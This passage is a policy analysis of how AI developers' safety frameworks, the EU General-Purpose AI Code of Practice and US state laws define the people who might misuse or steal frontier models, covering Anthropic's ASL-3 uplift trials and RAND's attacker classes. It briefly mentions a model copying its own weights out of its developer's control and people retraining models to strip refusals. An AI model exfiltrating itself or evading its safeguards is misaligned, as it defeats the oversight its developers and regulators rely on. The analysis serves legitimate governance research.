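| Meta, Feb 2025 | Low-, moderate- and high-skill actors | Loose | No | No | Implied | Loose: existing tools |
| Microsoft, Feb 2025 | People with limited scientific expertise | Loose | No | No | Implied | Loose: other available resources |
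| Amazon, Feb 2025 | "A non-subject matter expert" | Loose | No | No | Implied | Loose: public research and tools |
| xAI, Feb and Aug 2025 | None | No | No | No | Implied | No |

### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was the first model it had released under ASL-3 safeguards, while Sonnet 4 remained at ASL-2.

In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the lower threshold's protections, and that it might remove them later. Under its policy, Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. It could show this for the upper threshold, which concerns state programmes, but not for the lower one, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. If the policy had contained only the upper threshold, the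 same results would not have required any new safeguards.

Most of the evidence comes from the system card, a report on testing that Anthropic published with the two models. The test closest to the definition of uplift was a controlled trial in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

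The control group averaged 25%, participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic measured uplift mainly as the ratio of the score with the model to the score without it. It had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
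| Planning trial, ratio to control group | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Rules out ASL-3 below 0.50, indicates it above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | As above | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | 27 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4's ratio in the trial was below the 2.8 threshold. Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3, which seems right given how few people took part. The card reports a control group average of 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the true figure were 22%, the same Opus 4 score would give a ratio of about 2.9.

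No model could have reached the upper line of 5, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative line of 0.8 in "raw uplift" was also out of reach if "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not have confirmed the danger.

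Results from other tests were mixed. On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the threshold that indicates ASL-3 capability. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical error, and the specialists found that both models still made mistakes that would have stopped many actors. Neither model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening.

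The participants only roughly matched the person described in the threshold. Anthropic hired them through two contracting firms. The card calls them novices, but its account of the trial does not give their degrees. They had two days, not a year, and only wrote a plan. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker evidence than real-world attempts, which also depend on practical skill, materials and persistence. It ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on a U.S. government agency for nuclear and radiological ones, so the public case for a CBRN threshold was almost entirely about biology.

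There was even less evidence on the upper tier. One specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned Opus 4 over two days and found some uplift in at least one place, but no overall improvement over an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models scored clearly below the level of concern on four of six computational biology tasks. One specialist's opinion is a weak basis for judging what a team of PhD biologists could do, and Anthropic described its work on this threat as preliminary.

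Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards that followed. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The threshold that triggered them concerned people with basic training, but the classifiers applied to users at every level of expertise, with exemptions for organisations that Anthropic had vetted. This makes sense because a company usually cannot tell a novice from an expert by their messages. The actor in the threshold therefore determined when the safeguards came on, but had much less effect on whom they restricted.

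Anthropic's explanations of the decision did not always describe the same person. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the specific risk was "uplifting a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh". McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, had no university degree. A model that helped a science graduate, the policy's own example, might not have helped him.

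The decision also drew questions about the tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and examined whether developers' tests measure the danger from amateurs at all. Anthropic had at least tried the comparison on people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

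### How much help is significant

Anthropic's policy refers to "significantly" helping people and OpenAI's to "meaningful" assistance, but neither threshold includes a number, so even a full description of the actor would not determine when a model crosses it. Anthropic published the ratios of 2.8 and 5 in a system card. It writes one for each release, so it could choose different ratios for the next model without amending the policy.

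Ratios and differences can also rank the same results in opposite orders. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 4% has a ratio of 4 but adds only 3 percentage points. One that raises it from 25% to 63% has a ratio of about 2.5 and adds 38 points. The first model looks more dangerous under Anthropic's ratio, but the second would lead to far more successes if equal numbers of people attempted the same attack.

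The thresholds also leave unspecified how many of the people in a tier the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with a basic relevant background, that would be either 100 potential attackers or a million. An average score can't distinguish these cases, because a small gain for everyone and a large gain for a few can produce the same average.

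Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Instead of a number, it kept a list of the specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to add safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic had good reason to keep the list secret, because a list of the most useful steps toward a weapon would help an attacker. But the secrecy meant that outsiders could read which actors Anthropic was worried about without being able to check what the model would have to help those actors do. Anthropic's chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy would decide the meaning of any unintentionally ambiguous parts.

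## The EU Code on people who misuse a model, 2024 to 2025

In July 2025, the European Commission published the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). Independent experts were still finishing this guidance in May, when Anthropic made the kind of decision it covers and added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of what people with basic technical backgrounds might do with the model. The chapter refers to "malicious actors" and "misuse actors" but never specifies their training, their budget or whether they work alone. A developer that follows the Code has to supply those details itself, mainly when it writes risk scenarios, sets risk tiers and tests its models. It then has to defend its choices to a regulator, which a purely voluntary framework would not require.

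### Legal standing and drafting

Article 55 of the AI Act contains the binding duties. A company whose model carries systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks and their sources, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not mention who might misuse the model. Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing the Code or by using other appropriate methods, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later.

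Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The final chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, calls itself a guiding document and says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could therefore in principle find that a signatory had followed the Code and still breached Article 55. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but is not committed to the Code's list of risks or its definitions.

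The Code may also be temporary. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are operational rules that European standards bodies write. The preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a possible bridge until such a standard exists. A later standard could specify who might misuse a model, even though the Code does not.

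The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting, and nine of them signed the Safety and Security chapter. They received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The AI Act called for a final text by 2 May 2025, so the Code was about two months late.

Two of the chairs' drafting principles conflict when applied to descriptions of threat actors. The chairs wanted measures specific enough for companies to understand how to meet them, but also a "future-proof" text that could keep up with the technology. An exact description of an actor would be specific enough, but it might be out of date within a few years.

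### How the wording changed

The first draft, which the European Commission released in November 2024, did not mention an actor in its entries on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Elsewhere it listed kinds of "actor(s) driving the risk": a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent or no identifiable actor. Another line covered whether the harm was intentional. The list gave no levels of skill, but it would have encouraged developers to distinguish a lone attacker from a state programme. The drafters removed the list from the second draft, in December.

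That draft, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, added "malicious actors" to the CBRN entry. The phrase about lower barriers now mentioned people again, as it had in the G7 code but not in recital 110 of the AI Act. However, the G7 code's term, "non-state actors", indicated that the attackers did not work for a state, while "malicious" describes only their intent.

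The second draft also came closest to requiring developers to consider the same kind of actor, though only indirectly. Developers were to define their risk tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", following any AI Office guidance. Two companies could hardly have put their biological tiers on one scale if one measured help to novices and the other help to specialists. A month earlier, in the first draft, the chairs had asked whether any standard for such tiers was emerging. They removed the common scale in the third draft, explaining that it contradicted companies' flexibility to define tiers in different ways.

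The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, contained two examples that mentioned skill. One was a sample result of a risk estimate, "our model enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector X", which closely resembles OpenAI's threshold for experts. The other was a sample tier for a model that could automate cyberattacks at a scale typical of "well-resourced, state-level cyber organisations". This comparison describes the model's performance, and the person directing the model could be anyone. The chairs stressed that they were not necessarily endorsing the content of their sample tiers. Neither example is in the final text.

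| Version | Actor in the CBRN entry | Actor in the cyber entry | Actors elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | None | None | State, group, individual or AI agent; "bad actors" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "Malicious actors" | None | "Bad actors"; "potential misuse actors" in testing |
| Third draft, March 2025 | "Malicious actors" | None | "Malicious actors" as a source of risk; "potential misuse actors" in testing; an expert in a sample estimate |
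| Final text, July 2025 | "Malicious actors" | "Malicious actors" | "Malicious actors" as a source of risk; "misuse actors" in testing |

### The four risks in Appendix 1.4

Appendix 1.4 lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved" at any stage from design to use.

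The words "barriers to entry" suggest someone who cannot yet build a weapon. A trained virologist faces fewer of these barriers than a philosophy graduate, but she may still lack materials, a laboratory or any knowledge of chemistry. The words about impact cover people who could carry out an attack anyway but would do more damage with the model's help. Anthropic and OpenAI divide their thresholds in roughly the same way, between people with basic training and people with advanced skills. The entry is broader than a rule about novices because it also covers a model that is useless to beginners but makes an expert's weapon deadlier.

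The match is only approximate, since a state programme that had never worked on biological weapons could also face barriers to entry, and the entry does not state it. The entry also gives no number for "significantly" and no baseline for "lowering". The Code suggests that developers study what other models on the market can do, but it doesn't settle whether a model's help counts as uplift when a rival's model already offers the same help. Because accidents are included, the person involved need not be malicious and could be a careless researcher with a legitimate project.

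The cyber entry concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. It uses the same two phrases about barriers and impact, and its examples include finding software flaws automatically and scaling up attacks. The term "malicious actors" first appears in this entry in the final text. The wording could apply equally to a teenager running a ready-made tool and to an intelligence agency.

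The entry on loss of control, which concerns people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model, does not mention malicious actors. That is reasonable, since the model may cause the harm without anyone misusing it. The third draft mentioned "intentional modifications, or attempts to bypass safeguards" as possible causes, which implied that somebody might cause a loss of control on purpose, but the final entry leaves this out.

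The manipulation entry describes the targets as "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" who may not realise that anyone is influencing them. It does not specify who the manipulator is, so it could be a government, a company, a fraudster or the model itself.

The chapter does not use the words "novice" or "non-expert", or specify any other level of skill for people who misuse a model. It is much more precise about the people who test models, whose suitable qualifications include a PhD, recognised publications or three years' relevant work experience. The glossary also describes outside attackers who might steal a model, including their number and budget. By July 2025 the drafters could have borrowed a fairly detailed description of someone who might misuse a model from Anthropic's policy, so it seems likely that they left the level of skill open on purpose, though the chapter does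 not give a reason.

### Scenarios and sources of risk

Measure 2.2 is the first point at which a signatory has to consider who might misuse its model. It requires "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk. A scenario is a situation in which the risk might occur, and the developer decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. For CBRN risks, one developer might describe a biology graduate working alone for a year, and another five virologists with a private laboratory. The measure does not explicitly require a scenario to describe the attacker, but a later rule on testing refers to the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", so the drafters evidently expected at least some scenarios to include one.

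The third draft was stricter. It required developers to take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse, "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful". Each scenario had to explain how the harm could come about and identify the sources of the risk, based at least on a list of sources in an appendix. The list included the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors to misuse the model". Under these rules, a developer could hardly have written a CBRN scenario without considering who the attacker was and what they could do.

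The item about malicious actors remains in the final text, in Appendix 1.3.3, as part of the offence-defence balance. It covers more features of the people who might misuse a model than any other passage in the chapter. "Motivation" concerns intent, and "capacity" could include skill, money and equipment. "Number" refers to how many potential attackers exist, not how many work together on one attack. The appendix gives no values for any of these features.

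All three affect how dangerous a model is. In simplified form,

expected successful attacks = number of potential attackers × share who try × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose a million people have a biology degree and 10,000 are trained specialists, and that one in a million of each group tries to build a weapon each year. If a model adds 20 percentage points to the graduates' chance of success and 5 to the specialists', as in the earlier example, it adds 0.2 expected successful attacks a year among the graduates and 0.0005 among the specialists, 400 times fewer. But if a state programme staffed by specialists is certain to make one attempt each year, the model adds 0.05 expected successful attacks a year from that programme. The programme would then be the greater danger if its weapon killed more than four times as many people as a graduate's. These figures are invented, but Measure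 3.4 requires developers to estimate the probability of harm, which involves assumptions of this kind. The measure also allows an estimate as simple as "moderate", which could hide the assumptions completely.

Appendix 1.3.3 has a weaker role in the final text than the equivalent list had in the third draft. Developers now use it to identify systemic risks, but the Code already treats CBRN and cyber offence as identified. This makes it easier than under the third draft for a developer to argue that it doesn't need to analyse the number, capacity and motivation of attackers for the two risks where these matter most. The argument is not very convincing, because both risks also fall under the broader risks to public security that a developer must examine.

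### Measurable tiers

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to set systemic risk tiers for each of the four risks. The developer must define the tiers by model capabilities and may add other factors, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be one the model has not reached. The developer must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error.

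The word "measurable" may do more than "malicious actors" to make developers specify who might misuse a model. A tier for models that "significantly help malicious actors" is not measurable until the developer specifies whose uplift to measure, by describing the malicious actors or at least choosing people to represent them in a test. Two developers can choose differently and both have measurable tiers, but the same model might reach only one of those tiers. The second draft's common scale would have made this difference harder to defend.

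A developer can also avoid the problem at first by setting a tier that involves no person, such as a score of 80% on a test of virology questions. Such a tier describes a capability and is easy to measure. But the developer still has to justify it, and the danger a model poses depends on whether somebody could use its knowledge to cause harm. A model with a high score might greatly improve a beginner's chances of doing so, or it might mostly repeat what specialists already know.

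The rule that developers must define a tier their model has not reached may also lead them to consider more than one kind of actor. Once a model has reached a tier about novices, the developer needs a higher one, and an obvious choice is a tier about experts or state programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks with this structure. But the rule does not guarantee a tier for experts, because a developer could instead define the higher tier as giving novices more help.

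### Matching the skills of misuse actors

Appendix 3.2 is the closest the Code comes to a rule about misuse actors' skill. It covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by training it further, giving it tools or improving the prompts. Developers must be at least as good at elicitation as the misuse actors in their scenarios. If a scenario involves someone who can retrain a model to remove its refusals, testing only the version that refuses would not meet the requirement.

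The skill in question is skill with AI models, not weapons. A machine-learning engineer who has never worked in a laboratory might be excellent at elicitation but very bad at growing a virus, and an experienced microbiologist might be the reverse. Testers who match the engineer's skill with models learn what the model can produce, but not whether the engineer could turn that output into a weapon.

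The drafts differed on whether testing should depend on the attacker's ability. The first required developers to draw out, or elicit, a model's full capabilities and did not mention misuse actors. The second required elicitation that matched what those actors could realistically do. The third added that some "might not be able to fully elicit the model", and the chairs explained that testing should be proportionate to this. A developer might have used that passage to justify weaker tests by assuming an unskilled attacker. The final text requires elicitation to reach "at least a state-of-the-art level" whoever the attacker is, and also to at least match what misuse actors could do. Assuming a novice attacker should therefore not make this part of the testing easier.

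It could still affect tests that involve people. The Code lists human uplift studies as an example of a suitable method, but does not require one or specify who should take part. Tests must also give a reasonable indication of how the model would behave in the real world, and one way to show this is to document how the test differs from real conditions. If the scenario involves a biology graduate with a year and the participants are physics students with two days, a careful developer would record the difference, but the rule would not necessarily require it to recruit different people.

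### Limits on the developer's choice

The developer chooses the actor at each of these steps, but it cannot choose anyone it likes. It must describe and justify its tiers in its safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it internally. It must also submit a Model Report for each model, normally by the time it releases the model in the EU. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

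The Model Report contains much of what a regulator would need to identify the attacker the developer has assumed. It includes the results of the developer's risk modelling, the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model, and how the developer ran and scored its tests. Where relevant, it compares the model's scores with those of humans. The developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find anyone suitable. The Model Report includes any available reports from these evaluators.

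A developer might write CBRN scenarios only about state weapons programmes and find that its model gives them little help. If the same model greatly helped biology graduates, the developer would struggle to explain why the overall CBRN risk was acceptable. The CBRN entry in Appendix 1.4 covers lower barriers for malicious actors in general, not only states. Samwald and colleagues also included a rule that, in cases of doubt, signatories should interpret the appendix in good faith and in light of the probability and severity of harm. A serious reviewer would probably reject an obviously convenient choice of actor.

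The Code rules out some actors and requires developers to justify their choices, but it leaves many reasonable options. A developer could defend testing physics graduates because there are many of them, or students with a year of biology because they are more likely to succeed. It could also defend a baseline of 2023 tools or of current ones. Different choices could lead to different decisions about the same model.

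Under these duties, the AI Office also learns much more than the public does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken their safeguards. An outside researcher may therefore be unable to tell who a company thought might misuse its model, even when the regulator can.

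### Best practice and the state of the art

The Code also sets general quality standards, which on paper limit the developer further. Safety frameworks, model evaluations and risk modelling must be at least "state-of-the-art". Scenarios and tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

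One objection is that companies largely set these standards themselves. The glossary defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and reduce those risks at a given time. If the few companies under these rules all tested the same narrow group of people, that could count as best practice. The objection is strongest for scenarios and tiers, where the developer decides who the attacker is, because best practice can be enough to meet the definition of "appropriate".

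The rest of the chapter partly answers this objection. Its opening recitals state that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The tiers are also part of the framework, which must be state-of-the-art. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Academic researchers and government institutes can contribute to that forefront, so companies do not control it alone.

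Earlier drafts of the Code relied on other people to judge whether an evaluation was state of the art. The second draft defined such an evaluation as one that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do. The third draft relied on industry consensus or confirmation from the AI Office, and excluded methods the office had listed as insufficient. The final definition no longer mentions industry consensus, which makes it more independent of companies than the third draft's, but it does not specify whose opinion counts when researchers and companies disagree.

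Using either standard to choose an actor raises a further problem. The glossary's definition of best practice covers processes, measures, methods and techniques. A state-of-the-art method can show how to model an attack by a biology graduate, but whether to worry more about the graduate or a state programme depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm society should tolerate. A company could therefore use excellent methods throughout and still have chosen the wrong actor to model.

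Defining best practice by what providers accept might still lead to a roughly shared description of who might misuse a model in biology. Six Frontier Model Forum members share a biological threshold that refers to people with limited scientific expertise, which is some evidence of a common practice. A signatory that ignored such people would have to explain why it had departed from its competitors' practice. But the shared wording does not specify how limited the expertise is, how much money the person has or what they could do without the model. The description could also change if the companies changed their frameworks, because the glossary ties best practice to what providers accept "at any given point in time".

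The AI Office could define the actor more specifically without rewriting the Code. Under the chapter's recitals, signatories must interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the office on the AI Act, so guidance could recommend that every developer test people with a specified level of training against a specified baseline. The third draft's preamble noted that companies would have to sign any update to the Code, but it did not set the same condition for guidance.

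## The EU Code on people who steal a model

The Code specifies the skill, budget and number of people who might steal a model, but not of those who might misuse one. Theft can lead to misuse because the company cannot monitor a stolen copy or block its answers. RAND (2024) warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief with the weights could abuse a model almost without restraint. The main remaining cost would be computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief could also publish the weights, letting anyone use the model without its safeguards.

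### The Security Goal

Commitment 6 of the Code requires developers to protect their models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Under Measure 6.1, each developer must write a Security Goal that names the attackers its protections are meant to withstand. The goal must cover non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors", and the developer must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

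The Code's glossary defines non-state external threats as hostile operations by non-state actors roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but start with no access to the target organisation.

The definition of insider threats covers accidental leaks as well as hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems with access to the organisation's sensitive resources. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies its own weights to somewhere outside the company's control. The definition includes no figures for insiders' skill, money or numbers.

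A developer's Security Goal must cover both outsiders and insiders, even if the developer considers them unlikely to attack. Measure 6.1 lists both after the word "including", which the glossary defines as setting a minimum. However, Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief could download the more capable model for free.

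### RAND's five classes of attacker

The definition of outsiders almost certainly comes from RAND's 2024 report. The glossary does not give a source, but its definition has the same number of people, the same length of time and the same budget in a different currency. The description of infrastructure and access is also almost identical.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and developed five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) with expert input. The table compares these classes, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them, with the Code's definition.

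| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, outsiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access |
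| The Code's non-state external threats | About ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to EUR 1 million | Major infrastructure, no access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

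RAND's examples for OC3 are well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. OC4 covers standard operations by many leading state-sponsored groups, and OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most.

Each class has a matching security level (SL), so SL3 is the protection a company needs against OC3. To work out what each level required, RAND listed 38 attack methods and used the experts' views to score each one from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class. It generally placed the defence against a method at the lowest level whose matching class scored above 1. For example, if a method scored 1 for the first three classes and 2 for OC4, the defence against it would start at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A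 company that defends itself only against the Code's ten professionals may therefore have no protection against those eight.

Unlike RAND, the Code defines insider threats separately from outside attackers, and its definition also covers AI models and accidental leaks. RAND put insiders in OC3 with the ten outside professionals because a robust defence against either requires a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

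The Code's definition of outsiders also covers only "non-state actors", while RAND bases its classes on the resources behind an operation, whoever runs it. An intelligence agency's attempt to steal a model with ten people and $1 million could fit RAND's OC3 but would fall outside the Code's definition. This may matter little in practice, since defences that stop ten criminals should also stop ten spies with the same tools and budget.

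### From a security level to a description

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, probably required a RAND security level by name. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* mainly on that draft. In this sample document, an imaginary developer commits to security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals", with stricter requirements for riskier models. This evidence is indirect, because METR also drew on companies' existing policies and noted that its sample wording on safeguards was "not prescribed by the Code of Practice".

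RAND's report appears in Measure 7.3 of the final text, but only as an example of relevant guidance. Under that measure, developers must explain in their Model Reports how their protections meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with international standards or other such guidance. If the third draft did require SL3, the drafters replaced the term "SL3" with a description of the attackers that level was meant to stop.

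A description in the Code's glossary stays the same if RAND revises its scale. This gives developers more certainty, but it conflicts with one way the chairs suggested keeping the Code up to date in the third draft, which was to refer to outside sources that change over time, such as consensus standards.

The final text lists its own protections in Appendix 4, including encrypting stored weights, checking the backgrounds of staff who could reach unreleased weights, and isolating models so they cannot copy themselves out. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office.

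The final text does not specify which model capabilities require protection against stronger attackers. METR's imaginary developer promised security of at least SL4 before developing a model that could automate much of AI research. Under the Code, a developer must consider such capabilities but can decide for itself which additional attackers to protect against as a result.

### The thief and the misuse actor compared

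The table scores the Code's descriptions on the five features that specify an actor. "Fixed" and "loose" mean the same as in the earlier table of developers' frameworks.

| Feature | Non-state external threats | Insider threats | "Malicious actors" who misuse a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Nearly fixed: experienced cybersecurity professionals | No | No |
| Money and time | Nearly fixed: up to EUR 1 million over several months | No | No |
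| Group size | Nearly fixed: about ten | No | No |
| Intent | Loose: hostile | Loose: hostile, except in accidental leaks | Loose: malicious |
| Baseline | Loose: major infrastructure, no prior access | Loose: access to sensitive resources | No |

Two developers who wanted to test their defences against the Code's outsiders would probably hire similar teams. Each might hire ten professionals to attack its systems for four months at EUR 25,000 per person per month, which would use the full EUR 1 million. The words "roughly", "several" and "major" leave some room for disagreement, but much less than "malicious actors" does. The description is also more exact than those American legislators wrote. California's SB 1047 described sophisticated hackers without giving figures, and the original version of New York's RAISE Act referred only to "sophisticated actors".

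The mention of infrastructure makes the budget more informative, because a million euros buys more for a group that already has major infrastructure than for one starting with nothing. RAND pointed out that capable attackers, especially states, reuse tools they have already developed, so another attack costs them much less than building everything from scratch.

Infrastructure and access are only partly equivalent to the baseline that developers need to calculate uplift. For theft, a developer only has to judge whether the attackers could get in, not measure how much its model helps them.

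The definition does not specify which AI tools the thieves have. Suppose ten professionals using AI agents could do work that used to take a hundred people. One developer might treat them as ten professionals with better tools. Another might conclude that they were no longer "roughly comparable" to ten professionals, and would probably build stronger defences. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially over time.

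### Why the drafters specified only the thief

The Code does not explain why it gives figures for thieves but not for people who misuse a model. Any account of the drafters' motives is therefore an inference, although some of the circumstances are documented.

The most likely reason is that a detailed scale for classifying thieves already existed. RAND had designed its classes as a common vocabulary for companies and policymakers, and the close match between its wording and the Code's is strong evidence that the drafters used them. Companies had also accepted the need to protect weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy studied by August 2024 committed the developer to securing the weights of models with more concerning capabilities.

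The drafters could also have copied Anthropic's description of a misuse actor, but OpenAI's was different, and requiring all signatories to use Anthropic's would have meant choosing one competitor's approach over another's. RAND's scale was probably easier to adopt because RAND was not a company the Code would regulate.

RAND's classes also suit a minimum requirement because each one includes the abilities of the classes below it. A company that can keep out OC3 outsiders should also be able to keep out OC1 and OC2. The same is not true of misuse, because a model can help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all, or the reverse. If the Code had specified only a biology graduate as the misuse actor, a developer could have met the requirement without finding out whether its model helped a state weapons programme. The drafters would have had to specify several misuse actors and agree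 on each one.

Disagreement over baselines is another plausible reason the Code does not specify the skill and money of people who might misuse a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon had each chosen a different baseline, and the drafters could describe a thief without settling which to use. It is unclear whether the disagreement influenced them, since they could have specified skill and money for misuse and left the baseline open. The closest thing to a documented reason is that the chairs cited flexibility for companies when they dropped the common scale for risk tiers, but their explanation did not mention actors.

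Secrecy about how to make weapons seems a weaker explanation. It is a real constraint, and the Code suggests substitute tests where the real material is classified, but describing a person need not reveal which steps toward a weapon are hardest. Anthropic published its description of the people it was worried about while keeping its list of dangerous capabilities private. RAND published both its classes of attacker and a list of their methods, although cybersecurity also involves sensitive information.

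### States and other expected attackers

The Code's most detailed description leaves out the most capable thieves. RAND's OC4 has ten times the people and budget of OC3, plus state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers could each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A private group with thirty professionals and EUR 5 million would probably also be too large for the definition, although the word "roughly" makes the boundary uncertain.

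The drafters may have stopped at OC3 because higher levels are much harder to specify and achieve. RAND's experts agreed considerably more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5. METR noted in its example framework, written for the third draft, that security measures for SL4 and above had not yet been developed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who applied RAND's scale to research ideas as well as weights, concluded that a company could probably reach SL3 while keeping a recognisable structure. They expected SL4 and SL5 to reshape how companies operate and thought some measures might require government help. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the highest level, appeared only in 2026.

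The Code can still cover states through its definition of insiders, which is not limited to non-state actors. A foreign agent who gets a job at an AI company would count as an insider if the agent had access to sensitive resources. Every developer must protect itself against such an agent, even though the Code does not explicitly require protection against the same government's hackers.

States can also be among the "other expected threat actors", but under Measure 6.1 the developer decides which actors to expect. A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no state would try to steal it. A company with a weaker model might argue that states had better targets or could train something similar themselves. Even if two companies both named states, they could prepare for very different attacks, one by 100 people and the other by 1,000.

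The AI Office can review these choices because each developer must describe its Security Goal and protections in the Model Report, along with any available reports from outside security reviewers. For states, much as for misuse, the developer therefore defines the actor and a regulator can question the definition. The ten outside professionals are the only actor for which the Code itself sets the skill, budget and group size that every developer must plan for.

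## California and New York, 2025 to 2026

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. Its definition of a dangerous model refers to the level of help the model gives, "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, but does not specify who receives it or use the EU Code's phrase "malicious actors". New York's governor signed a differently worded law, the RAISE Act, that December, and in March 2026 the state replaced most of the act's text with California's. Under both laws, developers decide whose abilities their thresholds refer to.

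### The definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that develop these models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

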